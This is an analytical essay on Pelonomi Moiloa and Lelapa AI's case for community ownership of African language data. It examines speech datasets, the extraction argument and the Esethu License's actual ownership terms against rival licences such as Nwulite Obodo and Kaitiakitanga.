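# Pelonomi Moiloa on African data sovereignty and community ownership of language data

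## Moiloa, Lelapa AI and the shortage of African language data

Pelonomi Moiloa is a South African engineer and the chief executive of Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that builds transcription and translation software for African languages. She advocates data sovereignty, the claim that a people or country should decide how others store, use and sell data from and about them. Her main concern is language data, the recordings and texts that companies use to build AI systems. Very little of it exists for most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Moiloa argues for community ownership, meaning that the speakers of a language, as a group, should own or control the datasets that come from it.

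Moiloa studied biomedical and electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, then took a master's degree at Tohoku University in Japan. According to iAfrica, she led a data science team at Nedbank, one of South Africa's largest banks, from April 2019 to December 2022, working on card fraud among other things, and co-founded Lelapa AI that December. Her co-founders are Jade Abbott, who had built AI systems in industry, and the academics Vukosi Marivate, Benjamin Rosman, Pravesh Ranchod and George Konidaris. Abbott and Marivate had earlier co-founded Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages. Moiloa traces part of her interest in this work to her time in Japan, where she could not read her gas bill, follow most lectures or explain a head injury to a doctor. She could go home afterwards, but she points out that most South Africans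 deal with banks and hospitals in a language they do not speak at home.

Lelapa AI's main product is Vulavula ("to talk" in Xitsonga), a service that other companies plug into their own software. It sells mostly to call centres in telecoms and finance. When a bank customer explains a problem in isiZulu mixed with English, Vulavula transcribes and translates the call so that the bank's English-language systems can search and analyse it. Lelapa AI's *Vulavula Live* describes a version that works during the call, now in early access with selected firms. The range of languages is still modest. Lelapa AI's *Welcome to Vulavula* names isiZulu, Sesotho, Afrikaans, South African English and African French, and the company's *Release Notes* for October 2026 still label Sesotho and Afrikaans transcription as beta. *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported in September that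 the company wants to expand beyond Africa and add voice generation, which it has working in three languages. Moiloa's own business therefore needs a steady supply of the language data she speaks about.

### Why there is so little to collect

A low-resource language is one with little recorded or written material suitable for training AI, however many people speak it. isiXhosa, an official language of South Africa, has about 8 million native speakers and 11 million second-language speakers but still counts as low-resource.

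Developers of large language models get most of their text by copying it in bulk from the web, which works badly for African languages. None of the 34 most-used languages online is African, according to *Solve the African language problem for inclusive AI development*, a report by ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, on a keynote Moiloa gave to the agency in 2024. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* reports that less than one percent of widely used training data reflects African languages and settings.

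Moiloa gave her fullest explanation of the shortage in Tosin Sulaiman's podcast interview *Why AI struggles with African languages* (March 2026). Many African societies kept their history orally, so they left no large body of text. Colonial governments then stopped people from speaking or recording their own languages. Colonial authorities often made the records that do exist, and many are now in European archives that the African states concerned cannot use. Low internet use adds to the problem, because people who are offline add no text to the web. Speaking from memory, Moiloa put the share of people who get online by phone at about 22 percent. She concluded that "we can't scrape the archives, we can't scrape the internet."

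This account fits Africa as a whole better than it fits some of its languages. isiXhosa has a Wikipedia edition and a government magazine, so some text is readily available. Usable speech data is much scarcer, because someone has to type an accurate transcript of each recording.

The data that does exist is also less useful than the same amount of English data. Missionaries and colonial administrators used the Roman alphabet for languages it did not suit. The two o's in Moiloa's first name, for example, sound different but are written the same way. Spelling can also vary, and Egypt Independent gives three common ways to write the name of Rwanda in Kinyarwanda. In the Nguni languages, which include isiZulu and isiXhosa, one word can be a whole sentence. Moiloa's example is *ndiyafunda*, "I am learning" (she called it isiZulu, though the form is isiXhosa). Software that treats each word between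 spaces as one unit of meaning handles such words poorly. People also often switch between languages, and Lelapa AI found eight in a single episode of a prime-time South African soap opera.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, February 2025), a paper by Moiloa and fourteen others, reports about 61 hours of publicly available isiXhosa speech. In her 2024 keynote, Moiloa said that developers typically train a transcription model on hundreds of thousands of hours, and that Lelapa AI had made do with 150.

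The count of 61 hours is now out of date. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, December 2025) describes a new collection of about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, including 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 speakers. That raised the public supply of isiXhosa speech roughly ninefold. The collection is part of African Next Voices, which gathered 9,000 hours in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa (Semafor, *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa*, 2025). A grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta paid for the South African part. Most African languages still have little data, but a well-funded project can end the worst of the shortage for a particular language in a year or two.

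### From a recording to a working model

A speech dataset is a set of recordings, each with a transcript. It usually includes notes on each speaker, such as age range, gender and home region, so that developers can check whether a system works equally well for different groups.

Making a language dataset takes a lot of labour. For Swivuriso, Marivate and colleagues recruited speakers, tested their voices and equipment, and had each record about an hour at home, in sessions of at most twenty minutes. Speakers read some of this from a script. For the rest, they answered questions that teams of native speakers had written to get them talking, such as "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" Without the "why", they could answer in one word. Trained annotators then typed out every recording that passed review. Moiloa described to Sulaiman a looser method that Masakhane researchers had tried, in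 which they brought a community together, gave people prompts about their own lives and let them talk. Researchers can use a transcript of the conversation to train a transcription model, and a translation of it to train a translation model.

Developers usually start with a model that has already been trained on many languages and fine-tune it. For each of thousands of audio clips, the model produces a transcript, and the training software compares it with a human transcript and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct words more probable. Translation models are trained in much the same way, using pairs of sentences in two languages instead of audio and text. Finally, the developers test the model on speakers whose voices were not in the training data.

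The usual score for transcription is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words the person spoke. A ten-word sentence with one wrong word and one missing word scores 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because the machine can insert any number of words. Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, scored 223% on Setswana before fine-tuning and 13% afterwards.

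Marivate and colleagues also tested how the amount of data affects accuracy by fine-tuning Whisper on 50, 150 and 250 hours of isiXhosa. The error rates were 39.6%, 26.1% and 24.2%, respectively. The first extra 100 hours cut the error rate by more than 13 percentage points, and the next 100 cut it by about two. They trained each model for only one pass through its data, so longer training might change these figures. Still, the results suggest that a few hundred hours can bring most of the improvement, which fits Moiloa's view that small, well-chosen datasets are enough.

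The finished model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds it can run it without the recordings it was trained on. If a speaker later withdraws her voice from the dataset, every model already trained on it still works. Any conditions on use therefore have to be in place before the data changes hands.

In a data licence, the holder of the rights to a dataset states what others may do with it and on what terms. Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY 4.0, a standard open licence from Creative Commons, for Swivuriso. Anyone may copy the data, adapt it and sell products built on it, as long as they credit the creators and note any changes. The team added a statement against uses such as voice cloning, but CC BY 4.0 permits use for any purpose, so the statement probably depends on goodwill or on other laws, such as privacy laws. Other licences ban commercial use or are share-alike, which means that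 anyone who publishes an adapted version must release it on the same terms. Under the Esethu License, from Rajab and colleagues, non-commercial use is free and only non-African organisations pay a fee for commercial use.

Marivate, a co-founder of Lelapa AI, is an author of both papers. He and his colleagues wrote that their choice of an open licence for Swivuriso "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African language data. People who share Moiloa's general outlook, and even her company, evidently do not always choose the same licence.

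### Three meanings of "data sovereignty"

Calls for data sovereignty can mean quite different things. *Could a Zulu large language model enable growth of SA's digital economy* (Lourie, 2025), a newspaper column about a possible isiZulu language model, contains three demands in one line: "our data must stay here, governed by us, for our benefit." These demands concern location, control and benefit, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a woman in Mthatha, in the Eastern Cape, reads a magazine article aloud in isiXhosa for twenty minutes. The research project that recruited her stores the recording on a rented server in Frankfurt. A software company trains a transcription model on it and many other recordings, then sells the service to a bank in Johannesburg.

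Location is about where the file is stored and whose law applies to it. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act covers the woman's personal data, but storing the file in Frankfurt also brings in European rules and German courts. Governments tend to have this meaning in mind. Bulelani Jili, a Harvard researcher, told Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme that digital sovereignty is an attempt to reassert the authority of states over cyberspace. In another interview for the programme, Motolani Agbebi Peltola of Tampere University said that a growing number of African governments were adopting data localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data in the country.

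In the March 2026 podcast, this is the only meaning Moiloa gives to the phrase. She said that companies needing specialised chips to run their models mostly have to rent them outside Africa, which is a serious problem where the law forbids data from leaving the country. Her company seems to treat the matter as a practical one. Lelapa AI's *Multilingual Voice AI for Your Call Centre* offers hosting "locally or in the EU", and its *Release Notes* for July 2025 record a move of its translation resources to the EU region. Those pages concern a commercial service and its customers' calls, so they offer little guidance on where a community's dataset should be stored, but they suggest that Lelapa AI does not insist on African servers.

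Control is the right to approve or refuse a use of the data. Suppose another firm asks to use the Mthatha recording to build a synthetic isiXhosa voice for advertising. The decision could rest with the woman, the research project, the South African state, or a body representing isiXhosa speakers. *Why Data Sovereignty is Africa's Next Liberation Struggle*, an allAfrica opinion article from May 2025, assigns the right to decide to "African nations and communities" together. That arrangement works only while the two agree, and they would not if a ministry approved a deal that the speakers disliked.

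Moiloa supports community ownership of language data. According to an automatic transcript of the 2024 keynote in Digital Watch's *Organizing African talent to move humanity forward* (2024), she told her audience that they could not "open source" their way out of the problem. She argued that free access to models means little without computing power or support for communities to generate, own and license their own data. She did not use the words "data sovereignty" there, but owning and licensing the data would give communities control over it.

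Benefit is about who ends up better off. The bank pays the software company every month, while the woman in Mthatha may have received one fee or nothing. She might also gain if she is a customer and the bank uses the service to deal with her complaint in isiXhosa. Moiloa raised the issue in a 2023 interview for Context's *African tech startups take aim at AI 'colonialism'*, and compared the taking of data to the taking of Africa's material resources. Speaking of the communities "from whom we are extracting information", a "we" that included Lelapa AI, she asked, "How can we fairly reimburse them?"

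Any one of these demands can be met without the others. The Mthatha recording could be stored on a server in Johannesburg but controlled by a foreign company that keeps all the profit. It could also stay in Frankfurt while a trust of isiXhosa speakers approves each use and collects the fees. A law that kept such recordings inside South Africa would not by itself address ownership, which Moiloa discussed in 2024, or payment, which she discussed in 2023. It could also worsen the computing problem she described in 2026, since most of the chips are outside the country.

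## The argument that African language data is being extracted

In August 2023, Moiloa told Context that data could be "taken from us in the same way material resources were taken from us", then processed and sold back. She added that others could also use it to build technology that exploits Africans further, and had AI-powered misinformation campaigns in mind. She has returned to parts of this in later talks and interviews. Put together, her statements make roughly this argument:

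1. Speakers of African languages produce something of value.
2. Large firms can collect it without giving the speakers control or a fair return.
3. Those firms own the computing power and capital that turn it into products.
4. Speakers then pay for the products, or get poor service from them.
5. So control and benefit should stay with the speakers.

Moiloa described the taking and the selling back in the 2023 interview. She made the point about computing power in 2026, but to explain why it is hard to build AI in Africa, not as a step in this argument. She assumes that the data is valuable. She also leaves out a moral premise that the conclusion needs, that people who supply something valuable should control it or share in what it earns. Many people would accept that premise, but it is not trivial, since buyers of raw materials do not usually owe the seller a share of the finished product.

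### Is data like gold?

Moiloa told Sulaiman that, by her company's rough estimate, businesses miss out on $300 billion in revenue because they cannot deal with customers in local languages. That is the value of a finished service, and a single recording is worth far less. The isiXhosa speakers in the Swivuriso collection each gave about an hour of audio. The resulting model would have been almost the same without any one of them, and millions of other people could have taken that speaker's place. So each speaker has almost no bargaining power, although no one can build the model without speakers. This is probably the best reason to make the claim on behalf of a whole language group, though Moiloa does not spell it out.

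One objection to comparing language data with minerals is that copying a recording does not use it up. The gold that left South Africa is gone, but isiXhosa speakers still have their language and can record it again.

Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, offers a comparison that avoids this problem. In Stanford HAI's *Neema Iyer* (2022), she likens data to the crops of colonial West and Central Africa, as well as to South African diamonds. Crops grow back, but on Iyer's account communities were harmed because they were made to produce only for distant European buyers, so local markets never developed. African countries could likewise keep a copy of every recording and still lose out if foreign companies did all the processing. Copying also harms speakers more immediately, because they have nothing left to sell a company once it has the file.

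The comparison is weaker on coercion, because nobody forces people to read sentences into a phone as colonial powers forced them to mine and farm. Much of the writing on "digital colonialism" is also about a different kind of data. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, quotes a definition of the term as the extraction and control of citizens' data, with or without their consent, through networks that Western technology companies own. Salami's examples include Facebook's free internet scheme, which gathered information about its users, and Google's search and map services. Such data is a by-product of services people already use, which is seldom true of a transcribed isiXhosa speech dataset. Salami also counts 36 of 54 African countries with data protection laws, and only 26 with an authority to enforce them.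 Better laws would help individuals but would not give the speakers of a language any claim as a group, because they protect personal data.

### What there is to take

Moiloa says that developers cannot scrape African language data from the internet or the archives. If so, this raises the question of what anyone is extracting.

She overstates the problem for some languages. Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that helped create the Esethu Framework, reports in *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers widely use, are in African languages. But the lab also found that software had mislabelled a good deal of text, such as Hausa pages labelled as Arabic. The lab assembled 18.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 256 languages from existing open collections. Afrikaans and Kiswahili make up about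 half of that, while 173 of the languages have fewer than a million tokens each. So scraping works for a few big languages but fails for most of the others.

The lab had also helped make more African text accessible. Its campaign drew 85 contributors in 19 countries who wanted AI companies to find their languages. They picked 700 web addresses for Common Crawl to visit, and the archive gained 343,000 African-language pages.

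The colonial-era records in European archives fit Moiloa's description much better, because here somebody does lack a copy. But the institutions holding the records would have to fix that, and most of them are not AI companies.

Most new speech data comes from commissioned recordings. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 paid speakers of five languages for the Kenyan part of African Next Voices. Many contributors were uneasy about handing over identity and phone numbers. Some doubted the project's intentions, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. The team won them over largely by having respected local people do the recruiting. The contributors agreed to take part, so "taken" is the wrong word for their data, but whether they got fair terms is still an open question.

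Customer calls are the source of language data closest to Lelapa AI's own business. Someone who calls a bank about a lost card, in isiZulu mixed with English, produces the kind of speech that Moiloa says models handle worst. The caller wants the card replaced and cannot realistically negotiate over the recording. If a bank or its supplier trained a model on such calls, that would be a clearer case of extraction than the Kenyan project, and the company responsible could easily be African.

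In 2023, Moiloa claimed only that data can be taken, which is easier to defend than her company's claim that it has been. Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, which announced the Esethu Framework, asserts that "AI giants" have long used African language data freely without reinvesting in the communities that created it, but gives no example of a company or a dataset.

### Computing power and what speakers get

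The premise about computing power has better support. In the March 2026 podcast, Moiloa could think of only one or two data centres in Africa that rented out computing for AI on a commercial scale, though she said others were opening. She was surer of the one in Cape Town, which belongs to Amazon. She told the South African magazine Acumen that training a GPT-type model once takes as much electricity as 12,000 Johannesburg homes use in a month.

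But Moiloa also argues that African languages do not need models of that size. According to Acumen, Lelapa AI built its isiZulu models with 70% less data and 70% less computing than conventional methods require. If so, the large firms' advantage matters less than the premise suggests. The Swivuriso experiments partly support this. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a machine with two Nvidia A100 chips and cut error rates sharply, although they lacked the resources to train until the models stopped improving. But they started with models that large companies had already trained and released, including OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. An African university can adapt such models cheaply, but it depends on those companies continuing to release them for free.

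It is harder to say whether speakers lose out in the end. The fourth premise is difficult to refute because it covers both good products that people pay for and bad ones that fail them, but it leaves out good products that cost the speaker little or nothing. In September 2026, Moiloa acknowledged to Mzekandaba that models had become better at certain local languages, at least where developers had large amounts of data. People who speak those languages are presumably already benefiting.

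Moiloa's answer on price, as she told Acumen, is that large technology companies subsidise up to 90% of the cost of serving their customers and cannot do so forever. When the subsidy ends, she expects two billion people to be unable to rely on the technology for essential services. She could be wrong if models become cheap enough to run without it. A more immediate difficulty follows from her remark about data. If models improve where there is data, withholding it could leave speakers with worse services for longer.

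Poor service can be dangerous. After gunmen killed the Oromo musician Hachalu Hundessa in Addis Ababa in 2020, hate speech spread across Facebook and hundreds of people died in the violence that followed. Stanford HAI reports that Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. The article counts this neglect as a form of digital extractivism. That stretches the term a long way, because Facebook had invested too little in those languages and a working filter would have needed more data in them.

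Digitising a language also carries a risk. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, warns that states and companies can then monitor its speakers more easily. Software that detects incitement, for example, can also be used to identify dissidents.

In iAfrikan's *Pelonomi Moiloa On AI, Data, And Africa’s Next Leap* (2025), Moiloa urges Africans to turn their data into businesses, and presents ethical commercialisation as a route to technological self-sufficiency. Who "us" refers to in her 2023 remark therefore matters, because an African company could buy recordings cheaply, sell a product built from them to African banks and keep the profit. That would be a success for the continent's technology industry, but the speakers would be no better off than if the company were Californian.

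Even if all four premises hold, they do not quite establish that speakers should control their language data. Fair payment or free services could benefit speakers without giving them control. Chair says language is part of a person's identity, which is a reason for control that Moiloa's economic comparison lacks. Some elders refuse to have their language digitised because they see refusal as a way to protect the community, and payment would not address that concern. Younger speakers of the same language may be keen to have it digitised. Chair says the Hub often asks itself "who actually owns the language, who gives us permission", and has no settled answer.

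### The dispute over open data

African researchers disagree about what to do with the data once they have it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) studied Masakhane, Ghana NLP and the Kenyan project KenCorpus, and described communities whose interests often conflict.

Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, argued for openness in the same 2023 article as Moiloa's comparison with material resources. Sunbird AI lets companies and governments use all its algorithms and findings, and Mwebaze said it would rather spread "social good" than make money. The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025), by three leaders of African Next Voices, argues that large public datasets would help move African-language models out of the laboratory and into teaching tools and local services. Marivate and colleagues add that restrictions on access particularly hold back researchers in poorer countries.

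Lelapa AI has itself benefited from open data. According to ITWeb, it trained InkubaLM, a small language model for five African languages, on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets in public repositories. It then made its InkubaLM datasets available to others.

The argument against open licences is that they give everyone the same permission to use a dataset but not the same means. A company with thousands of chips can do more with the data than a university with two. Moiloa made a similar point in 2024 when she said that Africans could not "open source" their way out of the problem. Deshni Govender, who works on AI at the German development agency GIZ, told Acumen that if openness benefits big technology companies, it should benefit communities as well.

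Closing an open dataset would do more harm to a small African laboratory than to the richest company, even though the company can get the most out of the data. A large firm can arrange new recordings if it wants a language badly enough, but a small laboratory usually cannot. Openness favours the firm only when compared with terms that treat the two differently, such as those of the Esethu License.

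Google has arranged recordings of its own. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 14,100 hours of speech in 19 African languages, about 2,340 of them transcribed, plus studio recordings that bring the total to 27 languages. Makerere University, the University of Ghana and three other African organisations collected the data, with technical support from Google Research. Google says in *Introducing WAXAL* that these partners keep ownership of the data they collected. Diack and colleagues go further and call the arrangement "community-owned".

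The owners, though, are universities and other organisations, not the speakers of Luganda or Akan. They released the data under CC BY 4.0, so they cannot use their ownership to refuse or charge commercial users. Ownership therefore gives them very little continuing control and no guaranteed income, two of the things that data sovereignty might mean.

The release has brought real gains. Fine-tuning on WAXAL cut Whisper's average word error rate from 122.5% to 51.2%, so a model that had been useless now gets about half the words wrong. It also let Meta's MMS transcribe Dagbani and Ikposo, which the standard version could not, although it still got about three-quarters of the words wrong in Ikposo. Google Research credits the partnership with the first open dataset of speech from Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering, which few companies would have made for profit.

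About 11,760 hours of WAXAL have no transcripts. Developers can use untranscribed audio for an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns the sounds of a language before it learns to transcribe them. That stage generally takes much more computing power than fine-tuning, so the untranscribed audio is probably the part of the release that most favours large companies.

African Next Voices is similar in some respects. It received money from the Gates Foundation and Meta, and its South African recordings have an open licence. In both projects, African institutions agreed to give the data away, with support from companies that build speech models and can now use it. Moiloa's argument is most convincing here, because a team that cannot pay for its own recordings may have little freedom to insist on other terms.

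### Lelapa AI's investors and suppliers

Moiloa's company also depends on outsiders. *Repatriating Talent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Lelapa AI raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures, the Africa-focused fund Atlantica Ventures and Google's Jeff Dean. Dean, who invested privately, also co-wrote the WAXAL paper. Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM using computing credits from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and, like other companies in Africa, faces a shortage of processors there.

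It seems fairer to treat this as evidence for the premise about computing power and capital than to call it inconsistent. If a well-known company with an explicit mission to build African AI needs a Google executive's money and Microsoft's computers, a village language committee is unlikely to manage without similar help. Moiloa can take credits from Microsoft and still consistently think that the distribution of computing power is unfair.

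The argument is weaker if it concludes that control of the data would by itself keep the benefit with the speakers, because part of the income would go to the owners of the chips and part to investors. Moiloa's company, Lelapa AI, competes with Google and Microsoft, and would gain from rules that made foreign firms pay for data that African firms could use for free. Speakers therefore have an interest in asking what Lelapa AI would owe them under the same rules, though her commercial interest is no reason to dismiss her argument.

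## Who owns and controls the data under the Esethu License

The fees that foreign companies pay under the Esethu License fund new recordings. Whether speakers also gain control depends on who holds the rights to the data. Moiloa and ten of her fourteen co-authors on the paper that introduced the licence list Lelapa AI as an affiliation.

### The six steps and the licence

The Esethu Framework is a cycle in which one dataset helps to pay for the next. Rajab and colleagues divide it into six steps:

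1. Local linguists and data teams select and prepare the material.
2. Native speakers contribute the data.
3. Community representatives see to it that the licence shares out the benefits fairly.
4. The dataset's creators release it under that licence.
5. Researchers and African technology companies use it.
6. Non-African companies pay for commercial use, and the fees fund more data.

The Esethu License lets anyone use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the creators and to share any adaptations under the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement with the data partner, the organisation that administers the licence and collects the fees.

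African entities do not pay for commercial use, but they need the licensors' consent, because the licensors promise only that they "may permit" it. The licensors can also see who downloads the data for research. According to Lelapa AI's *Dataset Card for Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)*, users must share their contact details and accept conditions before they can download the first dataset, in which eight isiXhosa speakers read articles from a government magazine.

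### Why the authors wrote a new licence

Rajab and colleagues rejected open licences because they treat all users as if they had similar resources, which is much the same reason Moiloa gave in 2024. They considered ordinary proprietary licences too restrictive, because a paywall can shut out African researchers and small firms, and outsiders cannot check closed data.

Some of the authors had already worked on another dataset. Wilhelmina Nekoto, Jenalea Rajab, Jade Abbott and two colleagues produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of the Oshiwambo language of Namibia and Angola, with English translations. They never released them because they could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. Even a flawed licence could be better than withholding the sentences, which kept them from foreign companies but also from any Namibian developer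 who wanted to build a translation tool.

Rajab and colleagues also considered having a co-operative, a community-owned company or a data trust hold the data. In a trust, a trustee would manage the data for the speakers and have a legal duty to act in their interest. The researchers object that co-operatives often restrict academic use and are expensive to set up and run. They argue that trusts need complex legal arrangements and may not adapt well as people join and leave.

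The point about academic use is weak, because a co-operative of isiXhosa speakers could offer researchers the same free licence and charge companies the same fees. Cost is a better reason not to use a trust or co-operative. Ten hours of speech may never earn enough to cover a trustee's legal bills. But the authors expect the dataset to grow many times over, and they do not say how large it would have to become to justify the expense.

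### Two earlier licences

Rajab and colleagues drew on two earlier attempts to give communities more say over their data. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License sorts users by the wealth of their country. Its designers, the legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025), argue that standard open licences often fail to address power imbalances between the communities that supply data and the richer organisations that exploit it. The Kaitiakitanga licences come from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, and are named after the Māori word for guardianship.

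| | Esethu | Nwulite Obodo | Kaitiakitanga |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The dataset's co-owners, through the data partner | The dataset's provider, who sets what users in rich countries owe | The Māori guardians, who can refuse access |
| **Who pays** | Non-African commercial users | Users in high-income countries, in money or in kind | Negotiable |
| **Derived works** | Same terms if non-commercial, negotiable if commercial | Same terms; users in developing countries must keep the data within such countries | Guardianship extends to models and tools |

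The payment rules of the Esethu License and Nwulite Obodo differ most for Asian companies and Western universities. Nwulite Obodo counts a country as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. An Indian company can therefore build a product without paying, while an Oxford researcher owes whatever benefit the provider asks for, even if the research is non-commercial. The Esethu License requires payment from the Indian company but not from the Oxford researcher.

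Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, a report that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, notes that Chinese AI companies also do not have to pay the Nwulite Obodo charges. During consultations on that licence, people from Lelapa AI had argued that it should instead distinguish between Africa and the rest of the world. That distinction better addresses the worry about large foreign firms, but it also means that a two-person start-up in Bolivia has to pay.

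Nwulite Obodo has a better record than Esethu on involving speakers. The first dataset to use it was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Tarkowski reports that people who had helped create the dataset took part in workshops, designed the sharing arrangements and chose the licence. Rajab and colleagues describe no such process for ViXSD. Nwulite Obodo does not require one, so later projects that use it, such as the South African terminology collection *Mafoko* (2025), need not involve speakers in this way.

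Te Hiku Media has the broadest terms for derived works. The licence for Papa Reo, its language-processing service, extends guardianship to models derived from the data and to tools made with those models. Under the Esethu License, anyone who adapts the dataset for non-commercial use must share the result on the same terms, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether a trained model counts as an adaptation.

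Each new licence also makes datasets harder to combine. According to *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of more than twenty families of African language data, nobody can publish a dataset that combines share-alike data (CC BY-SA) with non-commercial data (CC BY-NC). A researcher could merge ViXSD with the openly licensed Swivuriso recordings and publish the result on ViXSD's stricter terms. Merging ViXSD with DhoNam would probably not work, because each licence requires the combined dataset to be released on that licence's terms. Standard licences can cause confusion too. Van Gassen found that Google's claim to have released WAXAL under CC BY 4.0 conflicts with WAXAL's dataset card.

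Most data creators may not be free to choose a license. Tarkowski reports Okorie's view that funders have enormous power over how African datasets are shared. Even Okorie and Marivate, who both helped write Nwulite Obodo, co-wrote the openly licensed Swivuriso.

### Who owns ViXSD

Rajab and colleagues write that under their framework the ownership and licensing of datasets "remains with the native-speaking communities". In an appendix to the version they published in July 2025, they explain that contributors irrevocably assign their data to the dataset's creators, who then own the rights to the recordings. The preprint they posted in February does not include this note.

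Contributors keep their moral rights, which usually allow people to claim credit for their work and to object if others distort it. The right to credit is of little use to a speaker identified in the dataset only as "xho_reader_003". Speakers can also invoke privacy law, including South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, to request corrections or limits on use. These rights do not allow isiXhosa speakers as a group to turn down a buyer.

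The contractual protection also looks weak. Rajab and colleagues acknowledge that the Esethu License contains no explicit privacy protections. Lelapa AI's dataset card asks users not to identify speakers, but it refers to speakers in Common Voice, a different dataset.

The owners are harder to identify. Rajab and colleagues refer to "co-owners" who control commercial use, and their extracts from the commercial agreement mention "the Parties" and "Party A", but they name nobody. The co-owners are most likely Lelapa AI and Way With Words, a South African company that produces transcripts and speech datasets. Lelapa AI hosts ViXSD, and the metadata in the *Dataset Card* credit Way With Words with the annotation. All the proceeds go to Party A to pay for new data. Producing that data is the data partner's job, so Party A is probably Way With Words. The University of Pretoria lab that worked on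 the framework might also be a party.

For future datasets, the agreement requires each party to ensure that its contribution is "indivisible" from the other's. This resembles the test for joint authorship in copyright law, so the clause seems designed to make the parties joint owners of those datasets. The published extracts contain nothing similar for speakers. The parties can also agree between themselves to spend the income from isiXhosa recordings on another African language.

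The word "creators" partly obscures who owns and controls the data. Rajab and colleagues rate their licence "High" for the agency it gives data creators, because the co-owners control commercialisation. In the appendix, however, the creators receive the rights, and the speakers are "contributors".

No organisation that represents isiXhosa speakers appears in the published documents. The framework's third step assigns a role to community representatives, but the authors do not name any or explain how they would be chosen. One candidate is the Pan South African Language Board, a public body with an isiXhosa committee, although its work is to develop and promote languages rather than sell data. The companies that made the ViXSD dataset seem to control its data, although Lelapa AI announced that the framework gives African communities "greater control over their linguistic data".

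### The case for stewardship

Rajab and colleagues also call the data curators "stewards", which is a more accurate and defensible description than community ownership. Nobody can ask all 8 million native speakers of isiXhosa to sign a contract. The eight people who recorded ViXSD have no mandate to act for the others, so leaving the rights with them would not have been community ownership either. A committee of speakers picked by Lelapa AI might only have made the company's control less obvious.

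Irrevocable transfer also has practical advantages. If speakers could withdraw their recordings, one withdrawal would remove roughly an eighth of the dataset, and researchers who had tested their models on those recordings could no longer repeat the tests. Commercial customers would also hesitate to pay for data that might be withdrawn. In return, the co-owners have agreed to spend the proceeds only on producing more African language data.

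Te Hiku Media is also a steward. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, the broadcaster remains the guardian, and individual Māori speakers do not vote on each request. But Te Hiku Media is a Māori organisation and has publicly committed to judging requests by Māori customs and values. The Esethu documents contain no equivalent standard by which isiXhosa speakers could judge the co-owners' decisions.

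Speakers would also struggle to enforce the agreement because they are not parties to it, and the parties to a contract can normally change it if they all agree. If the data partner stopped commissioning recordings, or a new owner of Lelapa AI wanted different terms, an isiXhosa speaker would have no obvious way to object. A trustee would owe the speakers a legal duty, which is the main protection Rajab and colleagues gave up by choosing a simpler arrangement. The co-owners could cheaply recover part of that protection by publishing the full agreement, including their names, and giving a small panel of speakers a veto over uses such as voice cloning.

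The arrangement is still clearer than some of Lelapa AI's earlier work. The published terms state that ViXSD's contributors cannot take back their rights. Lelapa AI's *Datasheet Lelapa X ASR Afrikaans* (2024) records that contributors knew their speech would go into a transcription system, but lists whether they could later revoke their consent as "Unknown".

### Four hard cases

Much depends on what counts as an African entity, and Rajab and colleagues give two definitions. Under the main one, an organisation qualifies if it is headquartered in Africa or majority African-owned, and organisations elsewhere with demonstrable ties to the continent can apply for a waiver. Later in the paper, they describe a stricter test for companies in Africa, which must be both registered and headquartered in an African country, and a looser one for companies outside it, which need only have an African "largest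 shareholding".

**A Lagos start-up with a Delaware parent.** Start-ups often incorporate in Delaware because American investors prefer it. Suppose one runs its business from Lagos, and foreign funds hold 70% of its shares. It qualifies under the main definition because its headquarters are in Lagos. Under the later definition, it fails the registration test, and the shareholding test is ambiguous. If the Nigerian founder owns 30% and no fund owns more than 10%, the founder is the largest single shareholder, but foreigners together hold a majority. The start-up could apply through a Nigerian subsidiary or ask for a waiver. It should probably get the waiver, since the licence exists to help companies like this, but it could not be sure in advance.

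An American firm's Nairobi branch is legally part of the American company, so the company would have to pay. But a Kenyan subsidiary with its head office in Nairobi satisfies both definitions, and the published extracts contain no rule about parent companies. On a literal reading, Google could get the data free through a Kenyan subsidiary, which would defeat the purpose of the fee. The co-owners could refuse, because they have only said that they may permit commercial use, but a clear rule would be better. South Africa's black economic empowerment rules offer an example, since they trace shareholdings through companies to the people who ultimately own them.

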